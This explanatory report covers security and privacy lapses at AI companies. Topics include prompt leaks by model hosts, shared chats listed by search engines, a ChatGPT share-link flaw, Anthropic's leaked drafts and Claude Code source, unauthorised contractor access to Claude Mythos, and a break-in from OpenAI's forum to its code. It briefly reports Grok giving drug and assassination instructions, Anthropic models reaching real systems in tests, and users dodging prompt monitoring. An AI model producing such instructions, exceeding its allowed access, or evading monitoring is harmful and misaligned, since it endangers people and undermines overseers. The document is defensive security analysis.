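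Novita described a mistake rather than an intrusion, so these are probably not the three companies that Dragos found compromised. A fourth host, the US company Atlas Cloud, had used MiniMax's data centres in Singapore to avoid sending customers' data to China. It stopped forwarding requests to MiniMax and told customers who had used the models involved to treat any secrets in their prompts as exposed.

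Dragos tested hosts and resellers, so its results do not show that every model developer leaks user data. Techno-Science makes the same point about AI providers in general. The findings do implicate one developer, MiniMax, in how it handled requests that reached its own cloud. They provide little evidence about how well developers protect their weights, since some of the hosts were running models that developers had already let other companies use.

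### Collecting, keeping and passing on data

The Mixpanel incident "was not a breach of OpenAI's systems", as OpenAI correctly said, but OpenAI had decided what data Mixpanel would receive. It said it used Mixpanel to understand how people used its products, which rarely requires names or email addresses because a random number is enough to recognise a returning visitor. If OpenAI had sent random numbers instead, the thief would have got browsers and cities but no easy way to contact anybody. OpenAI may have had a reason to send names and email addresses, but it did not give one.

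A company needs access records to investigate an intrusion, but those records don't have to contain what users typed, and they certainly should not contain working keys. DeepSeek stored all three together in its logs, so one missing password exposed them all.

Deleting logs quickly gives limited protection if anyone can read them in the meantime. Vyro AI, a Pakistani maker of chatbot and image apps and not a frontier developer, kept only two to seven days of logs, but on an unprotected server. Cybernews' *Millions could be exposed as AI chatbots spill data* reports that the server exposed 116 gigabytes of data, including prompts and login tokens. Search engines for internet-connected devices had listed the server in mid-February, and Cybernews found it on 22 April. Anyone who copied the logs every couple of days between those dates could have collected two months of prompts. A stolen token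 might also have given access to a user's whole chat history, including chats no longer in the logs.

Developers also have a security reason to keep conversations. In August 2026 Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of a user who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Each conversation might look harmless alone, but together they might reveal a planned attack. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's different responses. Anthropic planned to require 30 days of retention for its most capable models, though it expected this to be unpopular with customers and bad for business.

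OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) defines zero data retention as a commitment not to keep prompts or responses after the company has processed a request. OpenAI continued to offer this to eligible API customers and announced Private Safety Processing, a system meant to spot risks across several interactions while keeping that commitment. It planned to start introducing the system in September and to publish a technical paper. As an exception to zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse for manual review and reporting.

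Thirty days is slightly longer than the period DeepSeek's logs covered, so a successful thief could steal a substantial amount of data under Anthropic's plan. But the risk depends heavily on where the data are kept, and a separate store that few employees can open is far safer than a database without a password. OpenAI's approach would be better if it works, since there should be less to steal, although any system that connects one interaction with the next must carry some information forward. Customers cannot judge how private the scheme is without knowing what that information is.

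In the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI, a US federal court ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including "temporary" chats and chats that users had deleted. OpenAI said it would appeal. *For Survivors Using Chatbots, 'Delete' Doesn't Always Mean Deleted* (Torek, 2025) raises concerns about victims of domestic violence who had asked a chatbot how to get a restraining order. The court's order is a good argument for not recording sensitive material, since a company may not be able to keep a promise to delete it later.

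Once a company passes data on, its privacy promise also depends on everyone who receives the data. OpenRouter's *Zero Data Retention* explains that the setting of that name sends requests only to services with a no-storage policy. But a service may not follow its policy, and ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, notes that OpenRouter neither governs nor guarantees how outside providers handle data. Moore told Cybernews that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop". A host that honours the flag can still forward the prompt to a company that never agreed to honour it.

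Some intermediaries acknowledge the limits of what they can check. Tangle's *Zero Data Retention (ZDR)* describes a router on which independent operators self-report which provider they use. Tangle cannot verify these reports, so it excludes the operators from zero-retention requests. After the Dragos findings, OpenRouter withdrew zero-retention status from 125 services, some only as a precaution, and said they would have to pass tests to regain it. It also adopted Dragos's planted-secret method as a permanent check. This check should catch many leaks that a review of written policies would miss, provided hosts cannot recognise the test prompts and treat them differently.

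Moore advises customers to run models on their own machines, which is expensive, or to buy directly from a major provider. Those who still use a router should choose the host themselves and plant a few secrets of their own. Filters can remove passwords and keys from prompts before they leave the customer's systems, but they detect known formats, so they would miss a confidential business plan.

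## Shared conversations that became public web pages

Users also share conversations themselves, usually with the "share" button that most chatbots offer. The button copies the conversation to a web page with its own address, which the user can send to others. On Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, the copy leaves out attached files and any messages sent after sharing. Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats* explains that anyone with the link can open the page, even without a Claude account.

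A shared page's only protection is a long random string in its address. Nobody could guess the string, which can make the page seem private, but anyone who receives the link can forward or post it. In 2025 and 2026, people found large numbers of these pages from ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's chatbot Grok in ordinary web searches.

### Two instructions to search engines

A site's owner can submit a new page's address to search engines, for example in a list called a sitemap, as Pixel Envy's *Links to Claude Chats Were Indexed by Google and ‘Bing’* explains. Otherwise, a search engine has to find the address with a crawler, a program that reads web pages and follows their links. A single link on a page the crawler can already reach, such as a public forum, can be enough for it to find the new page.

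Site owners have two standard ways to limit how search engines crawl and list their pages. They can use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers not to fetch certain pages. They can also ask search engines not to list a page by putting a noindex directive in its code or in the header that the server sends with it. Both are only requests, though the major search engines generally honour them. The robots.txt standard, the IETF's *RFC 9309*, states that its rules "are not a form of access authorization".

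A robots.txt rule often does not keep a page out of search results. Google's *Robots.txt Introduction and Guide* warns site owners not to hide pages this way, because Google may list the address of a page it has never opened if other sites link to it. Such a result has no description, but it may include the words of the link. A noindex directive removes a page from Google's results completely, however many sites link to it. However, Google has to fetch the page to see the directive, according to Google's *Block Search indexing with noindex*.

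Google's crawler can find a shared chat when someone posts its link in a forum. If the page has only a noindex directive, the crawler opens the page, reads the directive and Google leaves the page out of its results. If robots.txt also blocks the page, the crawler never opens it or sees the directive, so Google may list the address despite the directive. Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex* notes that Martin Splitt of Google advises site owners not to combine noindex with a robots.txt block.

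### ChatGPT and Grok in summer 2025

In September 2023, the share pages of Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, did not set noindex correctly, and Google's own crawlers collected some of the conversations (Willison, 2023). Search Engine Roundtable reported that John Mueller of Google's search team declined to help the Bard team, citing an "honest results policy" and pointing to the public documentation.

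OpenAI deliberately let search engines list some ChatGPT conversations. Users who clicked "Share" saw a box labelled "Make this chat discoverable", with smaller, lighter text below it explaining that the chat could then appear in search results, according to a press description quoted in *ChatGPT users shocked to learn their chats were in Google search results* (David, 2025). OpenAI's help pages may have added to the confusion. They apparently once said shared links were not designed to show up in public search results, but this text later disappeared, according to Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore*.

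In July 2025 the business magazine Fast Company found nearly 4,500 ChatGPT conversations through Google, according to The Washington Times (2025). They included assessments of job applicants, disclosures about mental health, confessions of crimes and companies' private code, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls chat sharing tool after Google search privacy scare*. OpenAI first defended the label on the option that made shared chats searchable as "sufficiently clear", then removed the option on 31 July. Malwarebytes' *OpenAI kills “short-lived experiment” where ChatGPT chats could be found on Google* (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, calling it a "short-lived experiment". He acknowledged that it made accidental sharing too easy. OpenAI also began removing the pages from search results.

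Nolan (2026), in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*, gives a much larger figure, writing that almost 100,000 ChatGPT conversations were exposed on Google. However, Growtika's *ChatGPT Chats Were Indexed Then Removed From Search but Still Remain Online* reports over 100,000 publicly accessible chats, only some of which search engines had listed. The larger figure is probably the number of public pages, while Fast Company's is the number that one search found. Growtika adds that web archives had copied many of the chats long before OpenAI acted, and removing a page from Google does not delete those copies.

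Three weeks after OpenAI's change, Forbes (2025) reported that xAI had published hundreds of thousands of Grok conversations. Some of the listed chats broke xAI's terms of service. In one that Fortune (2025) reviewed, Grok explained how to make an illegal drug, and in another it gave detailed instructions for assassinating Elon Musk, who runs xAI. Grok's share links seem to have been open to search engines without users having to tick a separate box, which might explain why so many more chats turned up. It is less clear what xAI changed afterwards.

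### Claude, twice

Forbes found the same problem at Anthropic that September. Google had listed just under 600 Claude conversations, according to a second-hand count in Business Standard. Anthropic replied that it blocked search engines' crawlers and that the chats were visible only because users had posted the links online, according to MediaPost's *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search*. One user Forbes identified from a listed chat denied posting it. Both accounts could be true, since someone who received the link could have posted it without telling the user.

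On 25–26 July 2026, Reddit users found that a search limited to Claude's share pages returned a long list of conversations. Some contained cryptocurrency wallet keys, along with people's names and addresses. TechCrunch reporters found medical material, internal company documents, and the names and phone numbers of primary-school children. Nolan saw a chat labelled "shared by Anthropic" in which Claude had written explicit content that Anthropic's policy forbids.

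The results also included artifacts, the documents and small apps that people make with Claude. Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) mentions business plans, diagrams of companies' computer systems and plans for a clinical trial. Schneier's *Some Claude Chats Are Searchable on Google* (2026) mentions a therapy app.

Estimates of the number of chats vary widely. Mishcon de Reya's *Think before you link* (2026) cites more than 200 conversations, WIRED found about 612 results on Bing after Google's had disappeared, and The Decoder mentions thousands. The number of affected users remains unknown.

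Claude's share option was accurately labelled "Anyone with a link", but, as TechSpot points out, it did not clearly warn that search engines might list the page. Anthropic evidently did not want shared chats listed, since its robots.txt file had blocked crawlers from them since at least September 2025, according to WIRED. WIRED found no noindex tag on the pages it sampled. Search Engine Journal checked on 27 July and found a noindex directive in the server's response header, but the robots.txt block kept Google from reading it.

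WIRED may have checked only the code of the pages, or Anthropic may have added the header that weekend. The consultant Daniel J. Glover had reported the same conflict between the two instructions on 26 July, so any such change came very early. The difference hardly matters for Google, which could not read a noindex directive in either case.

Artifacts had a different gap. Search Engine Journal found that robots.txt did not list their addresses, so crawlers could read the contents. That probably explains why people could search artifacts by subject. On Monday 27 July, Axios could still find artifacts through Google but could no longer find conversations.

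The conversations disappeared quickly from Google but stayed longer on Bing and Brave. Anthropic may have asked Google to remove them, as site owners can, according to Android Authority's *Ever shared a Claude chat?* (2026). Many of the pages were still online for anyone who had kept the link. Anthropic's help page now says that every shared chat carries a noindex directive. It does not mention robots.txt, so it is unclear whether Google's crawler can read the directive. The page also tells users how to switch off a link, but an artifact made in the chat has to be unpublished separately.

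### User error or unsafe default

Anthropic told reporters that people who share a conversation "are making that content publicly accessible", and that nobody can discover the links unless users share them. Google spokesperson Ned Adriance put the responsibility on Anthropic, telling WIRED that no search engine "controls what pages are made public on the web", and that Google gives site owners clear controls over crawling and listing and always respects them. Google's documentation is explicit that site owners can keep a page out of its search results. But Google chose to list addresses that its crawler is not allowed to open, and the Bard case shows that the controls are easy to get wrong.

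Thousands of ChatGPT conversations ended up in search results, some of them highly personal. The case for user error is strongest here, since users had to choose a chat and then tick a box with a warning beneath it, but OpenAI decided that the design was at fault. A user sending a chat to one friend could easily have taken "discoverable" to mean that the friend could find it.

The argument is weaker for Claude, because users had no search setting to get wrong. Someone who posted a link in a forum chose to show the page to that forum's readers, but neither that person nor Anthropic chose to have Google list it. Ravindra Baviskar, an engineering director at the security company Sophos, called the episode "a design and default settings failure, not user error", since people cannot protect themselves from a risk they don't know about. Users still bear some responsibility for putting a wallet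 key on a page that any recipient could forward. But a working noindex directive takes the company almost no effort, and anyone who wants a wider audience can still post the link.

Baviskar recommended keeping shared chats out of search results unless users opt in, and making links fully revocable. ChatGPT already had an opt-in, so the wording and placement of the choice matter too. Anthropic is stricter on its business plans, Team and Enterprise, where only signed-in users can view a shared chat and outsiders need an email invitation. Extending this to everyone would prevent most accidental exposure, but recipients would need an account to read even a recipe.

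The repetition is harder to excuse. By July 2026 the problem had been reported at four companies, including Anthropic, and Forbes had pointed out that robots.txt gave no guarantee. Anthropic did not answer WIRED's question about the missing tag, so the reasons are partly guesswork. The best-known remedy from 2025, OpenAI's removal of a tick box, did not apply to Claude, which had no such box. Anthropic also believed, or at least told Forbes, that it was already blocking the crawlers. Once the 600 or so pages had dropped out of Google, the problem would have looked solved, although it could still affect new links.

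Anthropic would have found the problem by regularly searching for its own share pages, but Reddit users ran that search first. So many companies made the original mistake that it is weak evidence about any one of them. Repeating it ten months after a journalist had explained the weakness is better evidence of poor follow-up, at least in the team responsible for the website.

### A link that could open private chats

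In all these cases, strangers could read only what users had shared. Researchers at the security company Parameter Labs found a more serious flaw in October 2026. They showed that if a signed-in user opened a specially made ChatGPT share link, it could expose the user's conversations, including ones they had never shared, and take actions through their account.

ChatGPT's isolation of untrusted content failed. A shared chat can include a preview of a web page written by someone else, and ChatGPT runs the preview in a sandbox, a sealed-off frame that is supposed to have no access to the reader's account. Punto Informatico's *ChatGPT* explains that MathLive, an outside library that ChatGPT used for mathematical graphs, accepted messages without checking who had sent them. Content in the sandbox could therefore affect the main page, which had access to the account. OpenAI also restricted which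 scripts the main page could run, but Willison (2026) notes that the researchers got past this restriction too.

According to Infobae's *Un fallo de ChatGPT permitía acceder a conversaciones privadas* (2026), Parameter reported the flaw through OpenAI's bug bounty on 18 October. OpenAI reproduced it, raised its priority from P2 to P1 on 21 October and had blocked the attack by 26 October, two days before Parameter published its findings. RBC-Ukraine's *ChatGPT мог слить приватные чаты через одну ссылку* gives the same dates for the bug report, the higher priority and the fix. Eight days is reasonably quick for a repair, though the flaw may have existed for much longer.

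The researchers tested the attack only on their own accounts and said they had found no evidence of its use against real users. That is only mildly reassuring, because OpenAI, not the researchers, would have the records that could show such use. The flaw would have been much more useful to a blackmailer or a government than the March 2023 leak, because an attacker could send the link to a chosen person. The first version of the attack also required the victim to click on the preview, but in a later version, opening the link was enough.

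OpenAI paid $5,000, which Willison thought "a bit cheap for a vulnerability this serious". OpenAI had raised the flaw's priority within three days, so the low payment does not mean that it took the flaw lightly. As with the Redis bug, the flaw involved an outside library, MathLive, and other websites using it were potentially at risk. MathLive released a safer default on 31 October, three days after Parameter published its report. Its keyboard now accepts messages only from the site it runs on unless the developer allows others.

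## Anthropic's leaks and the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic left unpublished files open to anyone who knew how to request them, four months before strangers found Claude users' shared chats through Google. The files included drafts about Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had not yet announced. Within two weeks of the discovery of these files, Anthropic had also published the source code of its programming tool by mistake, and a few outsiders were reportedly using Mythos without permission.

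### Drafts in a public store

Anthropic used an outside supplier's off-the-shelf content management system (CMS), software for writing, storing and publishing web pages. The images, documents and drafts that staff uploaded went into a central store, where each file was public unless somebody set it to private, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* (2026).

The store did not require a login, so anyone with some technical knowledge could list its files and download them, including drafts that were not on the website. These drafts had even less protection than a shared Claude chat, whose address is impossible to guess.

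At Fortune's request, Alexandre Pauwels, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Cambridge, examined the material and found nearly 3,000 files that Anthropic had not published on its news or research pages. Many were harmless leftovers from old blog posts, such as logos and banners. The more sensitive files included a document about an invitation-only retreat for European chief executives and an image whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave.

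The most newsworthy leaked item was a draft announcement of Mythos, with headings and a publication date. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) quotes its description of the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic warned in the draft that models like Mythos would exploit software flaws much faster than defenders could respond. It therefore planned to offer Mythos first to organisations that could use it to strengthen their own software. Competitors learned from the leak that a larger and more expensive class of model was coming, and anyone hoping to get hold of Mythos learned its name about two weeks before its launch. Nothing Fortune described would have helped anyone build the model or find its weights.

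Fortune alerted Anthropic on Thursday 26 March, and the company closed the store that day. It is not known when the exposure began, but because files were public by default, each had probably been open since someone uploaded it, which could mean months or years for the leftover files. Roy Paz of the security firm LayerX had found the documents independently of Pauwels, so other people may well have found them too. Fortune's articles do not quote Anthropic on who else had downloaded the files.

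Anthropic blamed "human error in the CMS configuration" and said its own AI tools were not involved. It said the files were early drafts and that the problem "did not involve our core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data, or security architecture". That last claim is plausible because the files were in a website store on a supplier's system, and nobody has reported otherwise. But the default setting was at least as much to blame as the person who left it unchanged, because if every upload is public until somebody changes a setting, somebody will eventually forget.

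### The source code of Claude Code

The next leak came five days later. Claude Code lets Claude write and edit software on a customer's computer. Anthropic distributes it through npm, a public registry of code packages. Before a release, a build tool combines the source files and scrambles them into code that computers can run but people find hard to read. The tool can also produce a source map, which links the scrambled code back to the original so that the company's programmers can trace errors. A company that wants to keep its source code secret has to leave the map out of the public package.

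Version 2.1.88 of Anthropic's Claude Code included a source map. The map led to nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines of code, according to The Hacker News (2026). SC Media's *Claude Code source code inadvertently leaked* quotes software engineer Gabriel Anhaia, who said that one wrong setting in the list of files to include or leave out "can expose everything". It also reports that the map referred to a zip archive in online storage. If strangers could download that archive without a login, a second control had also failed, and leaving out the map would only have hidden the archive's address.

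The faulty version was public for a short time. *Inside Claude Code* dates the release to 30 March. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) says that the security researcher Chaofan Shou found the map on 31 March and posted about it on X. In a statement that day, quoted in Expert Insights' *Anthropic Accidentally Leaks Claude Code Source In npm Release Mistake* (2026), Anthropic said the release had happened "earlier today". Time zones may explain the discrepancy. Shou probably found the code within a day of its release, and Anthropic withdrew the package promptly.

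Anthropic withdrew the code quickly, but this hardly reduced the loss. Within hours, people had copied it to several public repositories, and *Inside Claude Code* reports that other users had made more than 40,000 copies before Anthropic removed it. The website files may have been publicly accessible for far longer, but only a handful of people are known to have read them.

Anthropic said the leak had not exposed any sensitive customer data or credentials, and described it as "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". Nobody broke in, but competitors could now read code that Anthropic had meant to keep secret, just as they could have if someone had stolen it.

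*Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the weights were not exposed either. The leak exposed the harness, the software around the model that tells it how to use other tools and contains some of its instructions and guardrails. According to Expert Insights, the code also included switches for unreleased features. Some of Claude Code's abilities come from the harness rather than the model, so a competitor could use the code to improve its own product. A determined competitor could already have worked out parts of the code from the scrambled version on customers' computers, but the leak made this much easier.

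Paz was more worried about what the code revealed about Anthropic's internal systems, such as how programs connect to them. He thought this could help sophisticated attackers get around the company's safeguards. It might save an intruder some time, but nobody has described how an attacker could use the leaked code to reach the weights.

Paz also suspected that someone had bypassed the normal release checks. Anthropic told Fortune that nobody had. If Anthropic is right, the checks could not reliably catch a source map, which is arguably worse than one employee bypassing them because any release could have had the same problem.

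Anthropic had reason to look for this mistake, because an early version of Claude Code had exposed its original code in a similar way in February 2025, and the company had taken it down. Other large companies make this kind of mistake too. In late 2025 Apple left debugging files in its redesigned App Store website, which made the site's code readable. But a program that rejects any package containing a source map is simple to write, and Anthropic had 13 months to add one. As with the shared chats, the repetition is stronger evidence of poor follow-up than the original mistake was of poor security.

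### Mythos from its first day

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, along with Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected organisations access. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and about 40 other organisations received access, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). In tests, Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, some in every major operating system and web browser, and had written working attacks on them. Anthropic wanted to give defenders time to repair their software before attackers had a similar model.

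On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos regularly since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and documents it had seen. The Next Web says the group also provided screenshots and a live demonstration.

Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reproduces a long extract from Bloomberg's report. The group met in a private channel on Discord, a chat service, and looked for information about unreleased models, partly by using bots to search for details that developers had left on public sites. One member, who was also Bloomberg's source, had received permission to use Anthropic models and evaluation software through work for a contractor that evaluated the company's models.

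The group made an educated guess at Mythos's online location, based on the format Anthropic had used for other models. Bloomberg's source said a recent data breach at Mercor had revealed that format.

Mercor is a start-up that helps several leading developers train their models. Few companies would treat a naming format as a secret, and this one became useful only to someone who already had a contractor's access to Anthropic's models. If Bloomberg's source is right, neither supplier's weakness alone would have allowed the unauthorised use.

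Guessing the model's address correctly should not have been enough to gain access. A well-designed service checks who is making a request and then, separately, whether that account may use the requested model. The contractor's account was genuine, so it would have passed the first check. If its permission covered only other models, the second check should have blocked access to Mythos, however the group had learned the address. Either that check was missing or ineffective, or somebody had given the account wider permission than intended, but Bloomberg's report does not establish which.

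Tymoteusz, a contributor to an online discussion of the case, thought it looked like the same mistake as the exposed drafts. In both cases, Anthropic or its supplier seems to have relied partly on outsiders not knowing where to look. But anyone could open the drafts without logging in, whereas the group reportedly needed the contractor's access to use Mythos.

### Confirmed facts and loose claims

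Anthropic confirmed much less than Bloomberg reported. It said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to Mythos "through one of our third-party vendor environments". CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* adds that the company had not detected a breach outside the vendor's environment or any compromise of its own systems. In these statements, Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied the guessed address, the use of Mercor's data or the date the access began.

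The wording suggests that Anthropic learned of the problem from Bloomberg. If so, the group had used one of the world's most closely restricted models for two weeks before the company noticed. The group still had access when Bloomberg published its report, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

The live demonstration is good evidence that the group could use Mythos in late April. The evidence that it had been using the model since 7 April is somewhat weaker, because it depends on the source's word and any dates in the documents and screenshots.

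The source also said that the group wanted to play with new models, not cause damage. Its members had reportedly avoided cybersecurity prompts and built simple websites instead so that Anthropic would not detect them. Gizmodo stresses that this account comes from a member of the group, who has a reason to make its behaviour sound harmless. The same person claimed that the group could use many other unreleased Anthropic models. Nobody has confirmed this, but if true, it would be more serious than the access to Mythos, because it would suggest that the fault affected restricted models in general. Anthropic could check both claims if its logs, or the vendor's, recorded every request.

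Other articles add details missing from the published extracts from Bloomberg. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026) says the group exploited shared accounts and API keys belonging to vendors that test systems for weaknesses. Underhill (2026), in *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, quotes a claim that users only had to change a model name. That would fit Bloomberg's description, since programs often specify a model by name in each request. It would also point to a missing permission check. Tom's Hardware says the contractor's worker gave colleagues access to the model, while Bloomberg describes the users as members of an online channel. Anthropic has not publicly confirmed any of these versions.

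Sources also disagree about when the group gained access. Schappert (2026) writes in a Fortune commentary, *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking*, that the group got in "in February, the same day of its debut", but the month is wrong. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* and The Next Web both date the announcement to 7 April, and Quiroz-Gutierrez, writing for Fortune a day before Schappert, put the access "earlier this month". Same-day access therefore means access on 7 April.

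Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation. Hackread noted in April that the company had not named the vendor or described the full extent of the exposure. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced changes to the company's security in response to later incidents in which Claude models had reached real computer systems during tests. The public still does not know how the group's access ended or what its members did with the model.

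### Use without the weights

None of the reports suggests that the group obtained Mythos's weights. Closing the account would end the group's access, but what a person learns from a model can remain useful. For example, a software flaw that Mythos finds for an attacker stays dangerous until someone fixes it.

Two weeks is a long time to have access to a model that works as fast as Mythos. The Next Web reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to look for serious flaws overnight and had complete, working attacks by morning. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Mozilla said it had used the preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. An attacker with the same access for 14 nights could have built a stock of unknown flaws to use later. A copy of the weights would still be worth more to an attacker, but temporary access might allow comparable damage in the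 short run.

Most of the measures that protect weights would not prevent unauthorised use of the model. An egress limit stops someone from copying terabytes, but a conversation with the model transfers very little data. Anthropic needed to control who could use the model, including through its suppliers. That requires separate permission for each restricted model, accounts that belong to named people, and access that ends when a contract does.

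Monitoring prompts for signs of hacking would probably have missed this group, if its members really did use the model to build websites to avoid attention. Monitoring accounts would have been more likely to catch them, because a contractor's account that starts using a model it wasn't assigned is suspicious whatever the model is used for.

Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, told Hackread that access controls "are a policy, not an architecture" and that policies fail. He recommended planting decoys inside a system to reveal intruders. Acalvio sells such decoys, but the advice suits this case well. If Anthropic had set up false model addresses in its usual format, anyone guessing addresses might have hit one and triggered an alert, much as Dragos's planted secrets did when thieves tried to use them. His objection to access controls goes too far, because a server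 can enforce a rule against contractors using Mythos by refusing their requests.

The Next Web describes the case as a vendor's security failure as much as a failure to govern the model. Anthropic shares responsibility because it chose its vendors and presumably decided which models they could access, just as OpenAI decided what data to send Mixpanel. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) notes that the group used well-known techniques, and recommends closer scrutiny of AI vendors.

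David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, doubted that any such preview could stay contained. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access across the 40 or so companies involved and that a leak "was bound to happen". A calculation with invented numbers supports the general point. Suppose that each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in during the preview, independently of everyone else. The chance of at least one leak among *n* people is:

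1 − 0.999ⁿ

If each person with access independently has a 0.1% chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak is about 18% with 200 people and 86% with 2,000. Adding partners helps more defenders but makes a leak more likely, unless the developer also reduces the risk from each person.

The count should also include people who work for contractors. The reported route went through a contractor that evaluated models, and such contractors may not appear on any list of Glasswing partners. Tech Brew (2026) notes that there was no full public list of who had Mythos. It also relays an Axios report that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency responsible for protecting critical national systems, had not received access. By Bloomberg's account, a group of hobbyists was using the model while CISA lacked access.

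Lindner said that if a random Discord group had got in, China already had too, but he gave no evidence. The inference is reasonable as a warning, because an intelligence service could recruit a contractor or steal one's login. The group's success makes access by a state more plausible but doesn't show that it happened.

The US government soon moved to control the use of such models. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the government imposed export controls on two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and that Anthropic suspended access to them. By 30 June the government had lifted the restrictions. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a limited group of approved US organisations, while Fable 5 was cleared for wider release. Limiting a model to approved organisations is only useful if the developer can keep everyone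 else out, including people who gain access through an approved supplier.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* treats the leaked drafts and source code and the unauthorised access to Mythos as signs of poor security at Anthropic. It proposes that developers give stronger protection by default to models riskier than their public ones. They would first need a full inventory of the models they use internally, including versions without safeguards, and a process for deciding which are dangerous. The inventory would also make it easier to specify which contractors may use which model. The essay describes the April access as a breach of "Anthropic's systems", which neither the company nor Bloomberg established.

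The case for reading the events together is fairly good. We can use the same method as for the March 2023 bug and suppose that each lapse is 1.5 times as likely at a firm with weak security as at one with strong security. Three independent lapses would then multiply the odds of weak security by 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4, raising a 50% chance to 77%. The true figure could be lower, because reporters and researchers probably watched Anthropic more closely after the first leak, and the third event may have been mainly the vendor's fault. It could also be higher, because Anthropic had leaked Claude Code's source once before.

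## From OpenAI's help forum to its internal code, July 2026

On 25 July 2026, three outside researchers broke into OpenAI's systems, getting from its public help forum to the monorepo that holds much of its internal code. They left a harmless sign of their visit and stopped. Anthropic had published source code by mistake in March, so reading that code required no break-in.

rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026), in *Hacking OpenAI*, give the most detailed account. These are the online names of Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini of the security start-up Hacktron. Their firm sells automated searches for software flaws, so it gains from a dramatic story. However, OpenAI confirmed that it had fixed a flaw on its side and paid for the report, and its replies to reporters did not dispute the main events.

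### How an image led to the monorepo

OpenAI's forum runs on Discourse, a popular forum program, and is hosted by the company that makes Discourse. Visitors can log in with their OpenAI account through single sign-on. This interested the researchers because they suspected that anyone who controlled the forum could get from there into OpenAI's other services. They knew from earlier work that Discourse itself was hard to attack, so they looked at the outside software it depends on.

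The flaw was in libheif, an open-source library that decodes HEIC and HEIF images, which are common on phones. A memory error in the library let a specially made image run code on the server. Libheif's developers fixed the error in 2025, apparently without labelling the change as a security fix. Discourse took its copy of the library from Debian, a version of Linux whose maintainers keep older programs in use and copy security fixes into them. The maintainers relied on libheif's developers to point out which changes mattered, and they had not copied this one. As a result, the forum's server still had the flaw more than six months after the fix.

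The researchers used a malicious image to gain administrative control of the whole forum. After the intrusion, Discourse added a sandbox for image processing, which might have confined the attack to the conversion program had it been in place earlier.

The server belonged to a supplier, so OpenAI could not fix it directly. But as with Mixpanel, OpenAI had decided what to entrust to the supplier, which in this case included the tokens that keep users logged in.

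A forum's token should work only on the forum. Mint's *Indian-origin researchers used Claude AI to hack OpenAI’s systems*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says that some of the tokens on the forum's server also worked for ChatGPT and that some of those belonged to OpenAI employees. The researchers could therefore take over the accounts of people who had logged in to the forum, without those people clicking on anything. OpenAI was responsible for this flaw and later narrowed what the forum's tokens could do, which suggests that they had been too powerful. With narrower tokens, an intruder could still have posted fake announcements or read private messages on the forum, but would probably have got no further.

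The employees' accounts also gave access to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which reads and changes code on a user's instructions. At least one employee had connected Codex to OpenAI's private area on GitHub, a service that stores code. GitHub treated Codex's requests as the employee's own, so the researchers reached the monorepo through that connection without having to break into GitHub.

The Discourse half of this path could have affected almost anyone. Hacktron's wider project, HEIF Heist, traced libheif to Slack, Meta, GitHub's product for large companies and several popular tools for building websites. The second half is more informative about OpenAI. In the earlier example of two companies running the same flawed forum, OpenAI is like the one whose employees log in with the same account they use for their work tools.

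### Three days in July

rootxharsh and colleagues give most of the times to within two hours:

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 July | The researchers start examining how Discourse handles images |
| 25 July, 05:00–06:00 | They gain control of the forum's server |
| 25 July, 08:00–10:00 | They report the problem through OpenAI's bug bounty |
| 25 July, 13:30–15:30 | They enter employees' accounts, reach the monorepo, update their report and stop |
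| 25 July, 22:49 | OpenAI confirms that it has fixed its side |
| 27 July | Discourse has a fix ready |
| 28 July | Discourse publishes a security advisory |
| 1 September | OpenAI awards $6,500 and marks the report resolved |

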